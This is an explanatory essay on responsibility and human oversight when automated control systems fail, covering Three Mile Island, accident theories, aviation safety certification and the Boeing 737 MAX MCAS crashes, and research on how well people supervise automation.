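# Safety oversight and blame when automated control systems fail

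## Automated control, its designers and its operators

An automated control system senses a process and acts on it without a person ordering each action. A thermostat is a simple example. More complicated ones include airliner autopilots, insulin pumps that set their own dose, the circuits that shut down a nuclear reactor, driver-assistance software, and AI agents that run commands on a company's servers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses a ten-level scale of automation from earlier research. At the lowest level the computer gives a person no help, and at the highest it makes every decision with no human input. The difficult cases are in between, where the machine does most of the work and a person watches it.

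The designer of an automated control system is the organisation that decides how the system behaves and what it requires of its user. The designer's management sets the budget and the deadlines. A regulator decides whether the design meets the safety rules. An operating company, such as an airline, a hospital or a power utility, buys the system and trains its staff. The operator uses or supervises the system when it acts. Operators usually have the least say over the design, and they are the easiest to find after an accident. Regulators are often less independent than they look. According to *Sources of Failure*, a textbook chapter on incident reporting, most of them cannot assess a complex system without considerable help from the companies involved, and they typically rely on those companies to point out which information matters.

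A design flaw here means a property of the system as specified or built that can cause harm even when every part works as intended. Responsibility for such a flaw is hard to assign because no part broke and the operator probably did something that looks foolish in hindsight.

### Three Mile Island

The best-known example comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose second reactor had been in commercial operation for three months. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and the reactor lost its normal way of shedding heat. Automatic systems shut down the turbine. As the reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, they opened a relief valve on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Eight seconds in, they dropped control rods into the core, which stopped the fission.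 The fuel still gave off about 6% of its earlier heat, as fuel does after any shutdown, and it needed water to carry that heat away.

Everything went as the designers planned until thirteen seconds in, when the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which was the command to close. Nothing on the panel showed directly whether the valve had closed. The four men on shift took the lamp to mean that it had, and reactor water drained out through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

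Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began pushing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor system. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He did so because the water level in the pressuriser was climbing fast, and operators were trained never to let the system fill completely, since a full system is hard to control and can suffer damage. But the gauge was misleading, because steam was soon forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the water covering the core fell. No instrument measured the water level in the core. By the time the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, at 6:22, the top of the core was out of the water. More than a third of the core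 melted, by Elish's account, though nobody has traced a death directly to the accident.

Elish collects examples of a short account of that morning, in which the automatic systems were protecting the plant until the operators switched them off. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Twenty years later, a local journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have been safe if the operators had left the pumps alone. The journalist was right about the pumps. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, also thought the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the crew had let the emergency pumps run.

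The crew also missed a lot. Pressure kept falling while the temperature of the coolant held steady, and the commission thought they should have recognized this as a clear sign that they were losing water. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's written procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. Frederick soon learned that the water there was more than six feet deep, did not know where it came from, and recommended turning off the sump pumps. Shortly after five the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. For the first eight minutes the crew also overlooked two closed valves on the emergency lines to the steam generators. Elish writes that those valves had no indicator in the control room, but the commission found two lamps,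 one of them hidden under a yellow maintenance tag. The commission also concluded that the eight-minute delay made no significant difference to the outcome, so this oversight counts less against the crew.

The other account is about why four licensed men misread so many signs at once. Some signs had an innocent explanation. The operators testified that the drain pipe normally ran hot because the relief valve or another valve already leaked a little, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200°F from before the accident. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave the crew no useful information.

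The most detailed version of this second account came from the Essex Corporation, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired to study the control room. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale mock-up of the panels from 280 photographs, had the crew walk through what they did in the first 150 minutes of the accident, and checked the room against military engineering design standards. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. On the panels for the reactor coolant, the pressuriser and the steam side, the displays failed 91% of the applicable criteria. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels. Malone and colleagues considered simulator practice the best way to learn diagnosis, but it took up 5% of training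 time in a programme that complied fully with government standards. They concluded that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies" but to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training.

The counts alone do not fully support that conclusion. Essex was a human-factors firm looking for human-factors problems, and a tally of failed criteria cannot show what a better panel would have changed that night. Two other facts are stronger evidence. Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, plants of the same period whose designers had planned the panels around the operator, came out better in the comparison, so a better control room was possible with the knowledge of the time. Another crew had also made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level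 rose, and the operators there cut back the emergency water too. That incident did no serious damage, but it makes the personal failings of either crew a poor explanation, because two crews at two companies misread the same gauge in the same way.

The Kemeny commission's findings support both sides, though they are often quoted for only one. Its members wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and they called inappropriate operator action the major factor that made it serious. They also judged that training had left the operators unprepared and had helped turn a small event into a dangerous one. They faulted the procedures, the control room and the failure of organisations to learn from earlier incidents, and they concluded that the NRC, as it was then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. They left open whether operator error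 explained this particular case, but wrote that with so many deficiencies an accident like it was "eventually inevitable".

### Cause, blame and payment

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. They seem to conflict because people treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and who must pay or face punishment.

The stuck valve and Frederick's use of the pump controls were both causes of the meltdown. Another was probably a leak in the plant's water-purifying equipment, which seems to have stopped the feedwater pumps. The leak had occurred at least twice before, and the company had not fixed the problem. Without any one of these three causes, the core would very likely have survived. It is therefore true that operator error caused the accident, but this is about as informative as saying that a valve caused it. In her criticism of the press coverage,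 Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but argues that the operators became a "moral crumple zone", her term for people who absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control.

A person who causes an accident is to blame only if they had a fair chance to know better and to act on it. The NRC's own safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1979), pressed this point within months. The agency's enforcement office had investigated only what the utility and its staff did, listed 36 potential violations, and fined the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, for 17 of them. The committee found that investigation "less than satisfactory", chiefly because of its narrow scope. One of the emergency procedures that the crew was accused of not following described confusing symptoms for a leak at the top of the pressuriser, which is where the leak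 was. Another, which told the crew to control the pressuriser level, was in the committee's view unacceptable for this kind of accident. The committee thought that it would be the wrong way to protect the public to treat an operator as guilty of a violation for using his best judgment against written guidance that may itself be wrong. It added that his judgment could still be appraised afterwards, which seems right, because bad instructions excuse only some errors.

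General Public Utilities, which owned the Three Mile Island plant, sued the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion. In a 1983 settlement, Babcock & Wilcox agreed to rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). That is less than 1% of the claim, and the owner could collect it only by buying more from Babcock & Wilcox. The owner also sued the NRC for $4 billion, alleging that government inspectors had failed to pass on what they learned from Davis-Besse, NZPA-Reuter reported. Insurers settled 19 injury claims by neighbours for $3.3 million in one batch. They called this "an economic decision" and not an admission of liability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. A judge dismissed more than 2,000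 other suits in 1996.

Criminal punishment had even less to do with the stuck valve. According to ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a single count about leak tests and did not contest the remaining counts. It paid $45,000 in penalties and put $1 million into a fund for emergency preparedness. The fines and settlements are a poor guide to who was at fault for the meltdown.

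### Reason, Leveson and Perrow

Some general theories of accidents try to look beyond the last person to touch the controls. The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active errors from latent conditions. Active errors are slips and misjudgments by people in direct contact with the system, with almost immediate effects. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators create earlier, sometimes by years, and that do no harm until something triggers them. Frederick's decision to cut the pumps was an active error, while the lamp wired to the command, the poor procedures and the unrepaired leak were latent conditions.

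The distinction is useful but easy to abuse. Even large organisations that never have an accident have latent conditions, so an investigator who looks for them will find some. *Sources of Failure* warns against concluding from one disaster that a company's safety culture (its shared habits and priorities about risk) must have been rotten. Its example is a fire on the Australian research ship *Aurora Australis*. The operators had fitted flexible fuel hoses without seeking the maritime authority's approval, and knowledge of some of the hoses was lost as engineers came and went. But the operators had also made repeated, serious attempts to fix the ship's fuel pipes.

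Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents in terms of control instead of errors. In her model, a system is safe when people and machines at several levels keep a process within certain limits. Lawmakers and regulators constrain companies, managers constrain designers and operators, and operators and automatic controllers act on the physical process. Each level sends instructions down and needs information back. Whoever is in control also relies on a picture of the process, and an accident becomes likely when that picture stops matching the real process. Three Mile Island fits this model closely. The lamp worked as its designers had wired it but gave the crew a false picture, and one level up, the lesson of Davis-Besse had not reached the people who needed it. Leveson's model does not single out a "root" cause, and it can explain an accident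 in which no component fails. It is less helpful for assigning blame, because it identifies every level where control was inadequate but leaves open how much each one should answer for.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in technologies that have two properties. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to another before anyone can work out what is happening. By "normal" he meant that such accidents come from the structure of the system and that better operators or managers will not eliminate them, not that they are frequent. He also argued that the obvious remedies conflict. Unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires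 strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other operations that seemed dangerous but had very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, and letting whoever knew most make the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, an organisation can achieve reliability and maintain it with continued effort.

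Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree largely about backups. The Berkeley group holds that duplication lets an organisation build a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. Perrow argues that each extra safeguard is also another part that can interact with the rest, and that it gives people another reason to assume someone else has checked. The disagreement is hard to settle from the accident record, because Perrow predicts that accidents will be rare, and decades of good results are compatible with that.

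Three Mile Island supports Perrow less than its place in his book suggests. The commission called such an accident inevitable *given* a list of deficiencies, most of which people could have fixed. The purifying equipment had leaked before. A relief valve had stuck open at a sister plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, with the same confusing gauge and the same wrong response. Perrow's defenders can fairly reply that warnings look obvious once an accident has singled them out from the many that came to nothing, and that fixing these faults would have left the next unforeseen combination in place. But the combination at Three Mile Island was hardly unforeseen, since most of it had already occurred at the Ohio plant.

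## How safety analysis comes to rely on the operator

Before anyone uses a system, engineers look for dangerous combinations of failures in a hazard analysis, a study of how the system could cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how likely. A design can pass this analysis because the engineers expect the operator to deal with its failures. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, one faulty sensor could make the flight controls push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing assumed in its analysis that the pilots would stop it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

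### From functions to probabilities

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US airliners. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that a design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer starts by listing what each system is for. One function of the tail, for example, is trim. The stabiliser, a small horizontal wing at the back, tilts to hold the nose at the right angle so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

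Next, the engineers ask how the function could go wrong. The stabiliser might stop moving, or it might move when it should not. They consider each failure alone and together with failures elsewhere, because two faults that are tolerable separately may be dangerous in combination. They do this early in the project and update the results as the design develops.

They then rate each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew. Each rating sets a maximum probability for the failure, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly.

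| Rating | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
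| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

Catastrophic failures must also meet a second condition: no single fault may cause one, however unlikely that fault is.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed there were at most a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen.

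Finally, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the limits. For a minor failure, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. For a hazardous or catastrophic one, engineers normally work out what would happen if each part failed. They also draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the bad outcome and shows all the combinations of faults that could lead to it. Where the outcome needs several independent faults, they multiply the probabilities of those faults. The FAA, or company employees acting on its behalf, then accepts or rejects the result.

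### How the pilot enters the calculation

A stabiliser that keeps moving nose-down will eventually put the aircraft into a dive, which is catastrophic if nobody is at the controls. If a pilot notices at once and stops it, the failure adds only a few minutes of work. Engineers may take that response into account when they rate the failure, which can lower the rating from catastrophic to major. The maximum allowed probability then rises 10,000-fold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the rule that no single fault may cause the failure no longer applies. The manufacturer can therefore use one sensor where it would otherwise have needed at least two.

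The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of crew error, so engineers make a yes-or-no judgement about whether they can rely on the crew's response to a failure. If pilots can recognise the failure and the remedy does not overload them, their response "can be considered to be satisfactorily accomplished". The engineers then in effect assign the pilot a failure rate of zero, whereas they assign a sensor a failure rate based on data.

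### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of an older airliner with larger engines. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. Boeing changed some aerodynamics and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed how Boeing had rated the risk and published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

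MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for fairly high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed as well. A tail surface has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further to make the same correction. Pilots tried the revised version in a motion simulator, and Boeing did not change the hazard rating.

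That rating was "major", even for an unwanted activation to the full extent of MCAS's authority. The rating largely explains how MCAS could depend on one angle-of-attack sensor when the aircraft carried two, since a failure rated major is allowed to have a single cause. Boeing engineers raised concerns about the single sensor during development, according to congressional findings reported in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*.

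Boeing justified the rating with simulator tests. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing concluded that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could hold the aircraft level, and would follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. But the engineers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the movement. That reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and bring up warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Without these warnings, the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem to diagnose than the pilots who later faced it in flight.

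On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker went off during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed back, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but did not fully undo the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

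The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with different pilots. They too trimmed against MCAS several times before noticing that the aircraft kept pushing its own nose down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

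After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 74.5°, about 59° more than the right. After the second MCAS activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have reconnected the motor, because the flight recorder captured two brief nose-up commands. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft began its final dive. All 157 people aboard died.

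### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing had assumed that a 737 MAX pilot would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, CBS News reported. The assumption followed accepted FAA certification standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, and Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same general assumptions about pilots on all its models.

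In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". In an e-mail that November, quoted by Fortune (2020), one employee told another, "The reaction time was long." Six internal reports over several years mentioned the outcome, according to CBS News, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers, and was not required to. The test became public through an 18-month congressional investigation, which ended with the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, listed "faulty assumptions about pilot response times" among the causes of the crashes.

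A ten-second reaction is about what older research would predict, though one pilot's slow reaction proves little. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two to three seconds to notice an urgent alert, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to start doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds.

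Pilots can be faster. In early tests of a collision-avoidance system that told them which way to steer, they responded in one to seven seconds, or in less than two when they had 40 seconds' notice of the conflict. They can also be much slower. In a French simulator study that the review also covers, Dehais and colleagues told pilots to speed up and descend, but the automation prevented this by levelling off. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening, and they took 18 seconds on average. Four seconds is therefore believable for a pilot who already knows what is wrong and what to do, but it is a poor estimate for one who must first make sense of a shaking column and conflicting instruments.

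Reaction time is only part of the explanation. The Lion Air pilots reacted to MCAS more than twenty times but never disconnected it, and the existing checklist did not obviously match what they saw. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever they used the trim switches. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not informed pilots about MCAS. The Ethiopian captain, who had the FAA's new instructions, began to trim back about twelve seconds after the first movement started and only partly undid it. Even the crew that saved its aircraft did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

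### A worked example

The following numbers, which are illustrative and not Boeing's, show the problem with setting the pilot's failure rate to zero.

Suppose that a sensor gives a false signal once in 100,000 flight hours, and that every false signal sets off a nose-down movement. The rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets the limit for a major failure. Now suppose that one crew in ten fails to recover:

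10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ losses per flight hour

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour is a thousand times the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 1.2 million hours and lose about one aircraft a year. Meeting the limit with the same sensor would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail.

The FAA made such an estimate after the Lion Air crash, concluding that 99 crews out of 100 could follow its new instructions and react successfully within ten seconds. It also projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the model if nobody fixed the problem, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate of 99 in 100 now looks far too high. At that rate, two crashes would be expected in about 200 such emergencies, but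 the NTSB describes three emergencies. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, and investigators hear about crashes more reliably than about recoveries, but a great many recoveries would have to have gone unreported to account for the difference.

A second sensor improves the numbers far more than any plausible improvement in the pilots. If the software compares two independent sensors and acts only when both report a high angle, a false activation requires both to be wrong in the same hour:

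10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

With two sensors, the risk is below the catastrophic limit even without relying on the crew. But when the sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from them which one is wrong, so the function has to shut itself off. In the example fleet, these shutoffs would happen about 24 times a year, and the aircraft must be safe to fly without the function. After the crashes, Boeing agreed to have MCAS use both sensors.

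The multiplication is valid only if the two faults are independent. Suppose one sensor fault in a hundred has a cause that also affects the other sensor, such as ice, a shared power supply, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both sides. Both sensors are then wrong at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. This kind of shared failure occurred on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the probes that measure airspeed became blocked together. Because failures can share a cause, the FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

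Hidden faults also undermine the calculation. If a bad sensor can go unnoticed for 100 hours, the chance that it is already bad when the other one fails can reach one in a thousand. The combined failure rate then rises to about 10⁻⁸. A working alert that compares the two sensors should prevent this. The 737 MAX had such an alert as a standard feature, but Business Jet Traveler reported that it did not operate on about 80% of the fleet.

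### The case for counting on crews

Designers still have good reasons to rely on pilots. A manufacturer that didn't count on crews to respond to failures would have to make every serious failure almost impossible or have the aircraft handle it automatically. Automatic protections, such as MCAS, add equipment that can also fail. The FAA includes crew procedures among eleven techniques for making a design tolerate failures, but notes that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

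Pilots also cope with emergencies that no designer has solved for them. In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus lost thrust in both engines after flying into a flock of birds. The crew ditched it in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. When investigators simulated whether the aircraft could have glided to an airport, they allowed the crew 35 seconds to understand the situation and decide what to do. That is much longer than four seconds, and probably more realistic for an unfamiliar emergency.

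Accident records understate how often crews succeed. SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk for test pilots, complained that safety reporting systems "always focus on pilot error". A crew that handles a failure and lands normally attracts little attention, and few people would know about the earlier Lion Air flight if the aircraft had not crashed on its next flight. The complaint is fair, and the missing data are a problem for the designer too. Without a count of recoveries, nobody can tell whether crews catch 90% of a certain kind of failure or 99.99%. In the worked example, an aircraft would be lost every year at the first rate and once in about 800 years at the second.

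### What the FAA now asks for

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, in force since 26 September 2024, added the "hazardous" class to US regulations and stated explicitly that no single failure may be catastrophic. Manufacturers already worked this way, and Boeing's analysis of MCAS would have formally met both requirements because it rated an MCAS malfunction as "major".

The guidance the FAA issued with the rule is more relevant to MCAS. A manufacturer that relies on a crew's response should now verify that the warning will appear in all the relevant conditions, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the crew cannot reliably respond as the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the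 system. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, should be included in the flight manual, and cannot substitute for sound design. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another way to comply.

Asking what a late response would lead to should have changed the MCAS rating, because Boeing's own test pilot had already shown the result in 2012. Congress has also addressed the secrecy by instructing the FAA to make manufacturers disclose newly discovered information that would materially alter their safety submissions. The FAA's *N 8110.120* reproduces that instruction. Today, a manufacturer would probably have to disclose a result like the ten-second test.

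Progress on measuring pilot behavior has been slower. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop proper tools to check assumptions about how pilots respond. Five years later the FAA still considered the probability of crew error impossible to quantify. Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency set a target of the end of 2025 for revised guidance on pilot reaction times.

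Manufacturers have meanwhile written some optional guidance. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), proposes that engineers identify a possible crew error, rate its severity with no protection in place, and then rate it again with the protections added. This is an improvement because the engineers have to write down how bad the error would be before they explain why it will not happen. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers which pilots to use in tests. The choice matters because, as Cardosi and colleagues point out, experts diagnose problems differently from novices, and professional test pilots are not the best guide to how ordinary airline pilots will behave.

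Tests with few pilots can also miss mistakes. When the FAA evaluates what training a new aircraft requires, usually only two or three crews take part besides the FAA's own pilots. If one crew in ten would mishandle a failure, a group of three crews would all handle it correctly 73% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake would require 29 crews, or about 300 if only one crew in a hundred would mishandle the failure.

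## What people can do when they supervise automation

Boeing's analysis of MCAS depended on pilots noticing a fault and correcting it within seconds. Many other designs also rely on a person, such as a plant operator, a safety driver or an engineer running an AI agent, to watch a system that usually works and step in when it doesn't. Psychologists were studying how well people do this long before the 737 MAX flew. Most of their results are discouraging, though people who cite them sometimes overstate them.

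### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

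Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who used to run the process by hand but now only watches it may have become a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, and they may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

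The operator also needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading. Psychologists call this situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, the person has no good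 way to check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

The paper is mostly argument and draws chiefly on industrial plants. Its half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so it does not transfer directly to a driver on a city street. But the paper's practical advice is still sound. It recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a failure is too fast for any person, the designer needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automation may need the most spending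 on training, since its operators get the least practice. That spending would offset some of the savings for a company that automates to cut labour costs.

None of this means that designers should try harder to remove people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), one of many successors to *Ironies of Automation*, defends human variability as an "indispensable asset" without which few of the usual remedies would work. The crew that ditched an airliner in the Hudson River is an example of the value of that variability.

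### Complacency in the laboratory

Automation complacency occurs when a person checks an automated system less after seeing it work reliably. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. In the experiment, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

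For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with variable automation. People seem more likely to stop checking a system that always behaves the same way.

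The same research also found, less famously, that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They were able to monitor, but did less of it when they had other things to do. This is a reason to doubt the general claim that people cannot supervise machines. But half an hour in a laboratory is short, and an experiment needs a fair number of failures to measure anything, whereas a safety driver may go for weeks without a serious one.

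### More automation, worse recoveries

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. These ranged from machines that gather or interpret information to machines that choose an action and carry it out. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings matched exactly, and −1 means they were exactly opposite.

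More automation generally went with better performance while the automation worked (average score +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing machines that only inform people with machines that help choose the action. The scores in those experiments were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for taking over. The analysts concluded that no degree of automation gives the benefits without drawbacks, and that people should keep some role in decisions where takeovers matter.

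The direction of these results is believable, but the exact figures are uncertain. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested a takeover after a breakdown, and only some of the six behind the −0.90 figure did. The participants were students in all but four of the 18. The ranking method also counts any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so it can miss a real effect in a small experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked at results from more complex work settings, have questioned whether the method can support any conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness.

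### Mode confusion and silent failures

An attentive operator can still fail by acting on a wrong belief about what the system is doing. This is called mode confusion because it often involves a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Suppose one dial on an autopilot sets the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another. A pilot who enters 3.3 for a 3.3-degree slope gets 3,300 feet per minute if the autopilot is in the other mode, which is nearly four times as steep at a typical approach speed. About ten of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in a list compiled in 2019 involved someone accidentally selecting the wrong mode or switching the system off, and about 15 involved a loss of situation awareness.

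Paying closer attention only partly solves mode confusion, because pilots can see what the aircraft is doing without knowing why, as most did in the French simulator study.

Some failures give the operator almost nothing to notice. Tan et al. describe automation whose reliability drops without warning, so its supervisor has to infer the change from scattered errors while carrying on with the work. Suppose, for example, an AI agent gets one action in 100 wrong, and five in 100 after an update. An engineer who checks every tenth action will look at ten of the next 100, and there is about a 60% chance that all ten are correct. An engineer who finds an error still can't conclude much from it, because the old version made errors too.

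### What seems to help

Better displays may help people recover from failures. In a presentation for NASA, researchers argued that showing people more of what the automation is doing can improve their response without giving up the benefits of automation, though they also asked whether this was "a free lunch". The 2014 meta-analysis found no advantage from clearer displays, but it had too few studies to rule one out.

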